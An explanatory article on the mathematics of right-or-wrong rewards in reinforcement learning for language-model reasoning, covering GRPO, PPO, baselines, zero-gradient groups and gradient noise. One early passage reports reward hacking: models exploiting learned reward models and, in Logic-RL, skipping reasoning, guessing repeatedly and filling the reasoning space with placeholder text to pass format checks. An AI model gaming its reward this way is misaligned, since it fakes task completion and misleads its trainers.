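# Sparse and high-variance rewards in reinforcement learning for mathematical and logical reasoning

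## How language models are trained from right-or-wrong rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trying things and receiving a numerical reward for the results. Developers of language models now use it heavily to teach mathematical and logical reasoning. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful solutions more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely. The model doesn't need to see a worked solution. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting went from solving 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, to 77.9%.

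The method depends on contrast between good and bad attempts, but many problems produce little or none.

### One training step on one problem

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, is called the policy.

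Suppose the prompt asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13 and tells the model to put its final answer in a box. The trainer, the software that runs the process, samples G complete responses from the policy. Each response is a rollout, the set of them is a group, and G is the group size, which is 8 in this example. The rollouts differ because each token is drawn at random. Some find that 7¹² leaves remainder 1, reduce the exponent to 4, and reach the correct answer, 9. Others start the same way but make an arithmetic mistake.

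A program called the verifier then checks the answer in each box and gives the rollout a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. This is an outcome reward, since it depends only on the final answer. The trainer converts the eight rewards into eight advantages, which are weights that are positive for rollouts it should make more likely and negative for the rest, and uses them to adjust the model's parameters. It then repeats the process with new prompts and rollouts. The goal is to raise the pass rate, p, which is the probability that one rollout from the current model solves the problem.

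In practice, each training step covers many prompts. DeepSeek's 2025 model trained on 32 questions per step with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512 rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sampled 64 rollouts per question.

### Why reward only the final answer

An alternative is a learned reward model, a second neural network that scores responses, which Shao and colleagues used. A policy trained hard against such a network tends to drift towards bad responses that the network scores highly, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek's researchers saw this happen in large runs, and *DeepSeek-R1* cites both reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain the reward model as reasons for scoring reasoning tasks by fixed rules instead. Comparing a boxed number with a reference answer takes almost no computation and leaves the policy much less to exploit. The company's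 earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also described rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation.

Rule-based rewards are resistant to exploitation but not immune to it. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles and found that it exploited their first set of rules. The model skipped the reasoning and answered at once, guessed repeatedly, and filled the space reserved for reasoning with phrases like "thinking process here". Most of these tricks got around the formatting rules rather than making a wrong answer count as right, which suggests that the correctness check was harder to exploit. Xie and colleagues tightened the rules until they judged them nearly unhackable.

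Rule-based checkers can also reject correct answers, for instance when an answer is in an unexpected form. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's results, notes that they fail in unusual cases. Partly to avoid such errors, the ByteDance and Tsinghua University researchers who built the training system *DAPO* (2025) rewrote their mathematics problems so that every answer is an integer.

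Right-or-wrong rewards work only for tasks whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek's training set held 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, because the company found it too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct. These rewards also ignore the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel out earns the same reward of 1 as a rollout with no errors. Process rewards, which score intermediate steps, are meant to address this second problem.

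### Logic tasks with checkable answers

Researchers often prefer logic tasks to mathematics because they can generate as many as they like and set the difficulty exactly. One such task is the knights-and-knaves puzzle, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from Xie and colleagues, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. These statements are consistent only if Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

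An answer to such a puzzle counts as correct only if it labels every character correctly, the rule used in the tests in *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Random labelling therefore has a one in four chance of success with two characters and a one in 256 chance with eight. The model that Xie and colleagues started from did better, but its accuracy still fell from 49% with two characters to 11% with five and 1% with eight.

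The other family is path-finding in graphs. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, use star graphs, which have several branches of equal length leaving a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the end of one branch, and the model must write out the path between them. With three branches and three nodes per path, an answer might be 4, 2, 7. Adding or lengthening branches makes the task harder without requiring outside knowledge, so researchers can study the lack of reward separately from missing knowledge.

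### From rewards to a gradient

To make a response more likely, the trainer needs to know which way to move the model's parameters. The score supplies that direction. It is the gradient of the response's log-probability:

s(y) = ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the policy, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to all the parameters. A small step along the score s(y) raises the probability of y, and a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm, and therefore the score, is a sum with one term per token.

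The aim is to raise the average reward, Σ π(y | x) R(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses and R(y) is the reward. For rewards of 1 and 0 this average is just the pass rate p. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, so

∇p = Σ π(y | x) R(y) s(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it by sampling rollouts, multiplying each one's score by its reward, and taking the mean. This is the REINFORCE gradient, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. It uses only the verifier's output, so the verifier can be a black box. The estimate is correct on average, but any particular sample may give a value far from the true gradient.

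With rewards of 1 and 0, plain REINFORCE gets nothing from wrong rollouts, because their scores are multiplied by zero. The usual improvement is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward, so that failures get a negative weight. This leaves the mean of the estimate unchanged. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so

Σ π(y | x) s(y) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇1 = 0

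The score averages to zero, so b times the score does too, as long as b does not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts.

The baseline can change how noisy the gradient estimate is. Suppose a toy policy has a single (logistic) parameter and two responses, one right and one wrong, each with probability ½. Their scores are +½ and −½. Without a baseline, a single sample gives a gradient estimate of ½ when the response is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of ¼. Subtracting a baseline of b = ½ from the reward gives ½ × ½ for the right response and −½ × −½ for the wrong one, so every sample gives exactly ¼. No baseline removes all the noise for a real model with billions of parameters, and a badly chosen one can add noise. A sensible starting point is the expected reward on that prompt, which gives little weight to a routine success on an easy problem and a lot to a surprising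 success.

### The critic, and what replaced it

The reward minus such a baseline is an estimate of the advantage, and methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), gets it from a critic, a second neural network trained alongside the policy to predict the eventual reward from the text written so far. When there is a single reward at the end, the simplest version gives each token an advantage equal to that reward minus the critic's prediction just before the token, so different tokens can get different weights. If a rollout goes wrong in its second line and the prediction drops there, the later tokens are penalized little for the failure. Other versions replace part of the final reward with the critic's later predictions, which is called bootstrapping.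 This reduces noise but can build the critic's mistakes into the gradient.

The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory use and computation. It is also hard to train well. Shao and colleagues point out that the reward typically arrives only at the last token, while the critic has to be accurate at every token. DeepSeek later added that long solutions often revise or contradict their own beginnings, which makes it hard to predict the end from the beginning.

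Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the critic and uses the average reward of the rollouts in the same group as its baseline. If three of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the baseline is 0.375, a fair estimate of the expected reward on that problem, obtained without a second network. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, dropping the critic saves close to half the memory of a run.

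Open-source work quickly dropped the critic, but the evidence on whether it was worth keeping is mixed. On a standard set of competition problems, DeepSeek found PPO considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly level after tuning. On knights-and-knaves puzzles, Xie and colleagues found PPO slow but clearly more accurate than GRPO, which was the weakest of three methods. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough comparison, with more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally led when each update used few rollouts. On mathematics, GRPO drew level with lightly bootstrapped PPO at 256 rollouts per update and overtook the heavily bootstrapped version at about a thousand. This may explain some of the earlier disagreement, since Xie and colleagues used a batch size of only 8. It also suggests that the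 group average GRPO uses in place of a critic is noisier, and that more rollouts make up for the noise.

### The GRPO formulas

For a group with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In words, it is the number of standard deviations by which the rollout's reward lies above or below its group's average. Many implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as in the formula in *CRAFT* (2026). A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

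Strictly, the group mean breaks the condition on baselines, because it includes the reward of the rollout it adjusts. This matters little in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other rollouts, which is a valid baseline. This constant factor only rescales the step. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes how much weight each problem gets.

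If three rollouts in the earlier group of eight reached 9 and five did not, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The positive and negative weights balance because three times 1.29 and five times 0.77 both come to about 3.87. *SPPO* (2026) gives the general rule for right-or-wrong rewards. If a fraction q of the group is correct, the advantages are √((1 − q)/q) for the right rollouts and −√(q/(1 − q)) for the wrong ones. The scale of the reward makes no difference, so a verifier that gives +1 and −1, as in *DAPO*, leads to the same two advantages.

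The advantage enters an objective that GRPO takes over from PPO. Its main ingredient is the ratio between the probability that the current policy gives a token and the probability it had when the policy wrote the rollout:

ρ = π_new(token | text so far) / π_old(token | text so far)

The contribution of the token is then

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. Put plainly, once an update has made a token sufficiently more likely (or less likely, if A is negative), there is nothing further to gain from pushing it in the same direction. The clip matters when the trainer takes several gradient steps on the same rollouts. On the first step ρ equals 1, the clip has no effect, and the gradient is the score times the advantage, just as in REINFORCE.

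Schulman and colleagues suggested an ε of 0.2. They tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The clipped objective averaged 0.82, and the same objective without a clip or penalty averaged −0.39. The right ε for language models is less clear. DeepSeek set it to 10 in one stage of its 2025 training, warning that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and a high one can make training unstable.

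Finally there is an optional KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. GRPO subtracts β times the following quantity for each token:

π_ref/π_new − log(π_ref/π_new) − 1

This penalty is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Researchers differ on how heavily to weight it. Shao and colleagues set the weight, β, to 0.04. For a later model, DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The DAPO researchers dropped the penalty, reasoning that a model learning to write long solutions has to move far from its starting point anyway.

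These formulas give every token in a rollout the same advantage. A rollout that correctly reduces 7¹⁰⁰ to 7⁴ but makes an error in the last multiplication gets −0.77 on every token, including those of the correct reduction. A rollout that contains a mistake but corrects it and reaches the right answer gets +1.29 on the mistake as well. Training therefore has to rely on good steps appearing more often, across many rollouts, in the successes than in the failures.

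### Where the signal fails

Because GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the group mean, the rewards contribute no gradient when all eight rollouts are wrong or all eight are right. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and only a KL penalty, if there is one, can change the parameters. Prakash and Buvanesh encountered the extreme case with star graphs that had ten branches and ten nodes per path. Their model never sampled a correct path, and training on those graphs alone left its success rate at zero.

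Mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong rollout, do give a gradient, but it is noisy when successes are rare. At a pass rate of 1%, only about one in thirteen groups of eight contains a correct rollout, and nearly always just one. Every token in that rollout then gets an advantage of √7, about +2.65, while every token in the seven failures gets −0.38. The update for that problem therefore depends heavily on which response happened to succeed, whether by sound reasoning or by a lucky guess, and a different correct response could have moved the parameters in a very different direction.

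## Why a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives no gradient

A unanimous group is one in which every rollout gets the same reward. Papers also call such groups zero-variance, silent or collapsed. A short calculation shows that under GRPO, the rewards of a unanimous group contribute nothing to the update. A related but separate result is that the exact gradient of the training objective is close to zero on a problem that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. Sampling more rollouts makes unanimous groups rarer but does not increase this exact gradient.

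### Equal rewards give zero advantages

Suppose all G rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, c. Then

mean = (c + c + … + c)/G = c

rᵢ − mean = c − c = 0 for every rollout

std = √((0² + 0² + … + 0²)/G) = 0

With the small constant δ that many implementations add to the denominator, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (c − c)/(0 + δ) = 0/δ = 0

The advantage is zero whatever the size of δ. Without δ, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined, and *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the advantage to zero in that case. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide, and the subtraction alone makes its advantage zero.

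The shared reward c cancels, so rewards of −1 and +1 give the same zero as 0 and 1, and lowering the reward for a wrong answer to −10 wouldn't help. A shorter proof uses the fact that the advantages in any group add up to zero, which Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. Answers with equal rewards have equal advantages, and equal numbers that add up to zero must all be zero.

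The clipped objective gives no reward gradient for such a group, because both of the terms it compares are multiples of A, which is zero. *ExTra* (2026) states as a lemma that the reward part of the objective equals zero for every setting of the parameters. The group's rewards therefore have no effect on the first gradient step or on any later step that reuses the same rollouts.

In practice, the advantages of a unanimous group may not be exactly zero. *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) warns that they may be ill-conditioned instead, depending on the implementation. Rewards of exactly 0 or 1 avoid this problem because a computer calculates their mean exactly. A reward such as 0.1 has no exact binary representation, so rounding can make the computed mean slightly wrong. The computed standard deviation is then about as small as the rounding error, and dividing the error by it can produce an advantage of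 ordinary size. A δ much larger than the rounding error prevents this.

Apart from rounding, the training signal disappears abruptly when rewards are only right or wrong. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared advantages in a group add up to Gσ²/(σ + δ)², where G is the group size, σ is the group's standard deviation and δ is a small constant. The paper presents this as a signal that fades as σ shrinks, but with right-or-wrong rewards σ can't shrink gradually to zero. In a group of eight, one correct answer is enough to give σ its smallest value above zero, 0.33, so with any ordinary δ the sum is either about 8 or exactly 0.

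### How much a mixed group contributes

Bay and Yearick give an exact formula for the update from a single group. Suppose k of the G rollouts are right, with at least one right and one wrong. The standard deviation of the rewards is then σ = √(k(G − k))/G. Let s̄₊ be the mean score of the right rollouts and s̄₋ the mean score of the wrong ones, where a response's score is, as before, the gradient of its log-probability.

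Each right rollout has advantage (1 − k/G)/σ, which equals (G − k)/(Gσ). Each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). The update g for this prompt is the average over the group of advantage times score. The scores of the right rollouts add up to k s̄₊ and those of the wrong ones to (G − k) s̄₋, so

g = (1/G) × [k s̄₊ (G − k)/(Gσ) − (G − k) s̄₋ k/(Gσ)]

g = k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², this simplifies to

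g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The direction of the update is the difference between the mean scores of right and wrong rollouts, so whatever they have in common cancels out. σ scales that difference. In a group that is all right or all wrong, one of the two means doesn't exist, so the update is zero.

Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, and the same algebra then gives a factor of σ². Dividing by σ therefore gives groups with mostly right or mostly wrong answers more weight relative to evenly split ones, which changes the training objective. The numbers for a group of eight are as follows.

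| Right rollouts (k) | GRPO advantage of each right rollout | GRPO advantage of each wrong rollout | GRPO factor, σ | Dr. GRPO factor, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.484 | 0.234 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.433 | 0.188 |
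| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.331 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

A single correct rollout in a group of eight gets the largest advantage in the table, but because it is only one of the eight, the group as a whole has a smaller factor than an evenly split group.

Bay and Yearick's description of σ as exactly the size of the update holds in their one-parameter example, where the difference between the mean scores is always 1, but not necessarily in a real model. The difference varies with the problem and the model, as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) caution about a very similar formula in *Goldilocks RL*. It also varies with k. When only one rollout is right, s̄₊ is the score of a single response, not an average over several, so the difference tends to be longer and more of it is noise. The identity is exact for the first gradient step on fresh rollouts with right-or-wrong rewards. Once the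 policy has moved away from the one that generated the rollouts, the ratios and clipping change the result, and a KL penalty adds another term.

### The chance of a unanimous group

For a given prompt and policy, the trainer samples the rollouts independently. The chance that all G are right is p multiplied by itself G times, and the chance that all are wrong is the same with 1 − p. Hence

P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

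| Pass rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | effectively 0% |
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem with a pass rate of 99% has the same chances as one with 1%.

Larger groups help much more at a pass rate of 10% than at 1%. Doubling the group squares the chance that every rollout is wrong, and squaring a number close to 1 hardly changes it. At a pass rate of 1%, a group needs 69 rollouts before it is more likely to be mixed than unanimous. At a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1, every group is unanimous, whatever its size.

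These figures apply to a single prompt. For a whole training set, the expected share of unanimous groups is the average of the formula over the prompts, as *I-SDPO* (2026) notes for the all-wrong case. Putting the average pass rate into the formula instead can be badly misleading. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 1% and half have 99%, the average is 50%, for which the formula gives 0.8% at a group size of eight. The true share is 92%. The formula is accurate when applied prompt by prompt. When Bay and Yearick drew small groups from 64 recorded answers to each of 215,608 mathematics problems, the share of unanimous groups came within two percentage points of the prediction.

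### Mastered problems and unlearned problems

Groups of answers that are all right or all wrong both give zero gradient, but the lack of a gradient is a bigger problem when every answer is wrong. A model that solves a problem on every attempt has little left to learn from it, so the missing gradient matters little. If the model fails every time, it could still learn a lot from the problem, but it has no correct answer to reinforce. *I-SDPO* also separates the two cases, since an all-right group isn't a failure to discover a successful response.

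A different training rule could still reinforce a group of eight right answers, since each is an example of how to solve the problem. Eight wrong answers show only what to avoid, and because any problem has a vast number of wrong responses, making eight of them less likely gives little guidance on what to write instead.

One group is weak evidence of either condition, however. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time will get all eight answers in a group of eight right 43% of the time. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, sampled 128 rollouts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each of 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The model solved 2,455 problems every time and another 2,147 between 121 and 127 times. Kim and colleagues used 16 rollouts per question in training.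 At that group size, each of those 2,147 problems would give an all-right group between 41% and 88% of the time, even though the model sometimes fails on them.

Ordinary training on those 2,147 problems raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the same number of problems with pass rates near 50% raised it to 44.0%. This is consistent with nearly solved problems supplying little gradient, although the replacement problems also came from a harder collection. Kim and colleagues got a comparable gain from the original problems by starting new rollouts partway through the rare failures.

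Eight failures are just as ambiguous, because they occur 43% of the time on a problem with a 10% pass rate and every time on a problem the model can't solve at all. More attempts would distinguish the two problems, since the model would soon solve the first.

### When the objective itself is flat

A group of answers can be all right or all wrong by chance. For a problem with a pass rate of 10%, the trainer may draw eight wrong answers, and the next eight may well include a right one. Would the difficulty disappear if the trainer could sample without limit and compute the gradient of the pass rate exactly?

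It would not, and for right-or-wrong rewards the reason is short. Let S₊ be the average score over all the right responses the policy could give, weighted by their probabilities, and S₋ the same for the wrong ones. The REINFORCE formula gives ∇p = p S₊. The scores of all responses together average to zero, so p S₊ + (1 − p) S₋ = 0. Combining the two,

∇p = p S₊ = −(1 − p) S₋ = p(1 − p)(S₊ − S₋)

If both average scores have length at most C, the gradient's length is at most Cp and at most C(1 − p). At a pass rate of 1%, the exact gradient's length is therefore at most C/100. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a version of this for tasks with three outcomes, where a response can succeed, fail, or give a fallback answer with its own reward. As any one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the combined probability of the other two.

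Mahrooghi and colleagues describe the chance of a unanimous group and the shrinking gradient as "two independent reasons" to avoid prompts with extreme pass rates, but this is true only for some methods. In Dr. GRPO, the average update over all possible groups, including the zeros from unanimous ones, is exactly (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. The updates from mixed groups are large enough to make up for the zeros, so unanimity makes the estimate noisier without shrinking its average any further. In standard GRPO, the average does shrink further. Bay and Yearick calculate that at a pass rate of 5%, groups of eight deliver, on average, only 54% of the update that very large groups would give.

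### The bound of Razin and colleagues

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result, which covers graded rewards as well as right-or-wrong ones. Let V be the expected reward on one prompt, with all rewards between −1 and 1. Then

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6 L γ × std^(2/3)

Here ‖∇V‖ is the length of the exact gradient, L is the number of tokens in the response, and std is the standard deviation of the reward over all responses the policy might give. γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw next-token scores at the point in a response where that effect is greatest.

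The expected reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so a small gradient doesn't mean that training has finished. If a grader gives nearly every plausible response a reward of about 0.3, the standard deviation is small and so is the gradient, even though the model is far from the best possible result.

The power of 2/3 comes from a trade-off in the proof. Razin and colleagues choose a distance d and divide the responses into those whose reward lies more than d from the mean and the rest. By Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the outlying responses have a total probability of at most std²/d². Razin and colleagues show that these responses add at most 4Lγ × std²/d² to the gradient.

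For the other responses, the argument relies on the softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Making one token more likely makes the alternatives less likely, so only differences in expected reward between possible next tokens matter. Every remaining reward is within d of the mean, so those differences are at most 2d, and the contribution of these responses is at most 2Lγ × d. Reducing d tightens this limit but loosens the first one. Setting d = std^(2/3) makes both limits proportional to std^(2/3), and their coefficients, 4 and 2, add up to the 6 in the combined limit.

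For right-or-wrong rewards, the theorem is much looser than the simple argument above. At a pass rate of 1%, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the theorem's bound is roughly 1.3Lγ. The quantities in the proof also imply that no response's score is longer than 2Lγ, so the simple argument limits the gradient to 0.02Lγ, about sixty times less. But the theorem is more general, and it shows that replacing binary rewards with graded ones helps only if the grades differ among responses that the model is likely to produce.

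Learning can be slow even without sampling error. Razin and colleagues showed this with small image and text classification tasks, which had so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient without sampling. They first trained each model to spread its probability over several labels, and for some inputs they left out the label that would later earn the reward. Reinforcement learning with exact gradients then failed to reach a high reward on those inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised training on the correct labels succeeded quickly.

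In a simplified linear model, they also proved that when the initial standard deviation is small, reducing it tenfold makes the minimum time that reinforcement learning needs about a hundred times longer, while the maximum time that supervised training needs grows only by a constant amount. Their larger experiments used GPT-2 and T5, small and now outdated language models, on tasks such as summarization and dialogue. The theorem doesn't depend on those models, although L and γ take different values in larger ones.

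A prompt with a tiny gradient remains negligible beside the others even with Adam, the standard optimizer, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch. The classification experiments used Adam and still stalled.

The theorem has two limits. It bounds only what a prompt contributes to its own improvement, so training on other problems may still raise that prompt's pass rate. It also applies only at a single moment, so a small gradient could in principle grow quickly once the parameters begin to change. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) largely addressed the second limit in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by proving that low reward variance also flattens the higher derivatives, which keeps the gradient from growing fast. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the average initial variance to the power −1/3. If that variance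 is a thousand times smaller, the guaranteed minimum time is ten times longer. The proof allows for a KL penalty but assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The bound uses the average variance over all training prompts, so it guarantees little about a hard problem in a set that also contains many problems of medium difficulty.

### What a critic or a fixed baseline changes

The exact gradient is just as small under PPO, which has a critic, as under GRPO, which doesn't, so the missing critic doesn't explain the problem. At the start of each PPO iteration, while every probability ratio is still 1, the expected gradient of PPO's objective equals ∇V, so the bound of Razin and colleagues applies unchanged. As the policy takes further steps on the same rollouts, PPO's expected gradient can differ from ∇V, but by no more than a constant times the distance between the old and new response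 distributions.

A more accurate critic doesn't change the expected gradient either when PPO uses the actual final reward, because the critic then serves only as a baseline. With bootstrapping, however, the expected update can be sizeable even where the true gradient is almost zero, but the excess comes from the critic's errors and doesn't necessarily point towards a higher pass rate.

A critic or a fixed baseline does change what happens on a particular unanimous group. Take a fixed baseline of 0.5. Eight wrong rollouts now get an advantage of −0.5 each and eight right ones get +0.5, so the update is no longer zero. How much of it is useful? In the all-wrong case the update is −0.5 times the mean score of the eight rollouts, and the formulas above give the average score of wrong responses as

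S₋ = −(p/(1 − p)) S₊

The update therefore points, on average, towards right responses. But at a pass rate of 1% this average is only about 0.005 times S₊, while the random variation in the eight sampled scores doesn't shrink in the same way. At a pass rate of zero, S₋ is exactly zero, so the whole update is noise for this problem. It is easy to make the advantage nonzero, but that doesn't guarantee that the update contains any information about how to solve the problem.

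A critic can help locate a mistake even when all eight rewards are the same, because it predicts the reward at every token. Suppose it predicts 0.3 at the start of a solution and only 0.05 after a bad step. If the final answer is wrong, the simplest version of PPO gives the first token an advantage of −0.3 and the tokens after the bad step −0.05. With heavy bootstrapping, the bad step gets roughly the change in prediction, −0.25, and steps that leave the prediction unchanged get about zero.

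That information comes from the critic's experience with other rollouts and problems, so it is only as good as the critic. In their comparison of PPO and GRPO on mathematics, Wei and colleagues let the critic see the reference answer and a worked solution, both hidden from the policy. Even a perfect critic helps little on problems the model always fails or always solves. It correctly predicts a reward of 0 at every token in the first case and 1 in the second, so the prediction matches the reward and every advantage is again zero. A critic is more useful when the pass rate is moderate and the group's answers are all right or all wrong by chance.

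Past rewards can provide a baseline without a second network. Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, write the advantage as (R − b)/s, where R is the reward, b a baseline and s a scale. GRPO takes both b and s from the current group, and *BV-Blend* mixes in running averages from earlier prompts with similar wording or content. If those prompts have earned 0.4 on average, a group of eight wrong answers gets a negative advantage and a group of eight right answers gets a positive one.

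## Why rare successes give noisy gradients

When one response in a group of eight succeeds, GRPO assigns it an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the success has as much weight as the seven failures combined. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages are smaller (0.875 and −0.125), but their ratio is still seven to one.

The update follows the difference between the mean scores of the right and wrong rollouts, so when there is only one success, the update also reflects that rollout's incidental features, such as its notation, detours and any mistakes that happened not to matter. Suppose the scores of rollouts with the same verdict have variance v. With one success and seven failures, the success's score has variance v and the failures' mean score has variance v/7, so the success contributes seven-eighths of the variance of the difference. With four successes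 and four failures, that variance is v/4 + v/4, or v/2, which is less than half the 8v/7 of the uneven group.

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *HPO*, attribute the problem to the failures instead. When successes are rare, negative advantages far outnumber positive ones, and they argue that the many failures can suppress partly useful reasoning. They multiply every negative advantage by a factor α between 0 and 1, and tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model diagnosing faults in 5G networks. The final reward was 0.72 with α = 1, 0.83 with α = 0.6, and 0.84 when the trainer set α automatically from the share of positive advantages in the batch. With α = 0, which ignores the failures, the reward was 0.71 and the average answer shrank to 16 tokens. The number of failures can't be the whole explanation, because the advantages in a group add up to zero however many failures there are.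 A factor below 1 makes that sum positive, which adds a net push towards the successful responses and may be why the method helps.

### How the noise grows as the pass rate falls

The earlier toy policy, with one parameter θ and two possible responses, gives an exact formula for the noise at any pass rate. Let p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) be the probability of the right response. The right response has score 1 − p, the wrong response has score −p, and the true gradient of the pass rate is p(1 − p).

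With p as the baseline, a single rollout gives one of two gradient estimates:

right: (1 − p) × (1 − p) = (1 − p)²

wrong: (0 − p) × (−p) = p²

The first occurs with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the average is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p), which is correct. The two values differ by (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, so the standard deviation of the estimate is |1 − 2p| √(p(1 − p)). Averaging over N rollouts divides this by √N. Dividing again by the true gradient gives the noise relative to the signal:

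relative error = |1 − 2p| / √(N p(1 − p))

For small p, this is about 1/√(Np), so the noise depends on the expected number of successes, Np. A large number of rollouts can still give a noisy gradient estimate if almost all of them fail.

With 16 rollouts and a pass rate of 30%, the relative error is 0.4/√3.36, or about 0.2. At a pass rate of 1%, it is 0.98/√0.158, or about 2.5, so the typical error is two and a half times as large as the gradient. In this case, 85% of batches contain no successes and give an estimate that is only 1% of the true gradient. Most of the rest contain one success and give an estimate about six times the true gradient. Reducing the relative error to 0.2 at a 1% pass rate would take about 2,000 rollouts.

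*SPEED-RL* (2025) expresses this idea with a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the gradient divided by the variance of its estimate. In the example, the ratio is 21 at a pass rate of 30% and 0.16 at 1%. As the ratio approaches zero, the expected improvement from a single training step becomes negligible.

The one-parameter policy leaves out a lot. It has only one right response, so at a pass rate of 50% the formula gives no noise at all. A real model can solve a problem in many ways, each with its own score. If v is again the variance of the scores among responses with the same verdict, and D is the squared length of the difference between the average right score and the average wrong one, the same calculation gives

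relative error = √(((1 − 2p)² + v/D) / (N p(1 − p)))

The ratio v/D is probably large, because most differences between two long solutions are unrelated to whether they are correct. If v/D is 10, a value chosen only for illustration, the error with 16 rollouts is about 1.7 at a pass rate of 30% and 8.3 at 1%. The gradient is still much noisier when successes are rare, but it is now noisy for moderately hard problems too.

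The formula also covers only one prompt, while a training step averages gradients over many. How much this averaging helps depends on whether the gradients from different problems point in similar directions. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of pairs of problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. They found that the gradients were nearly perpendicular at the start of training and more aligned later, so early in training the other problems in the batch can't do much to correct a misleading update from one rare success.

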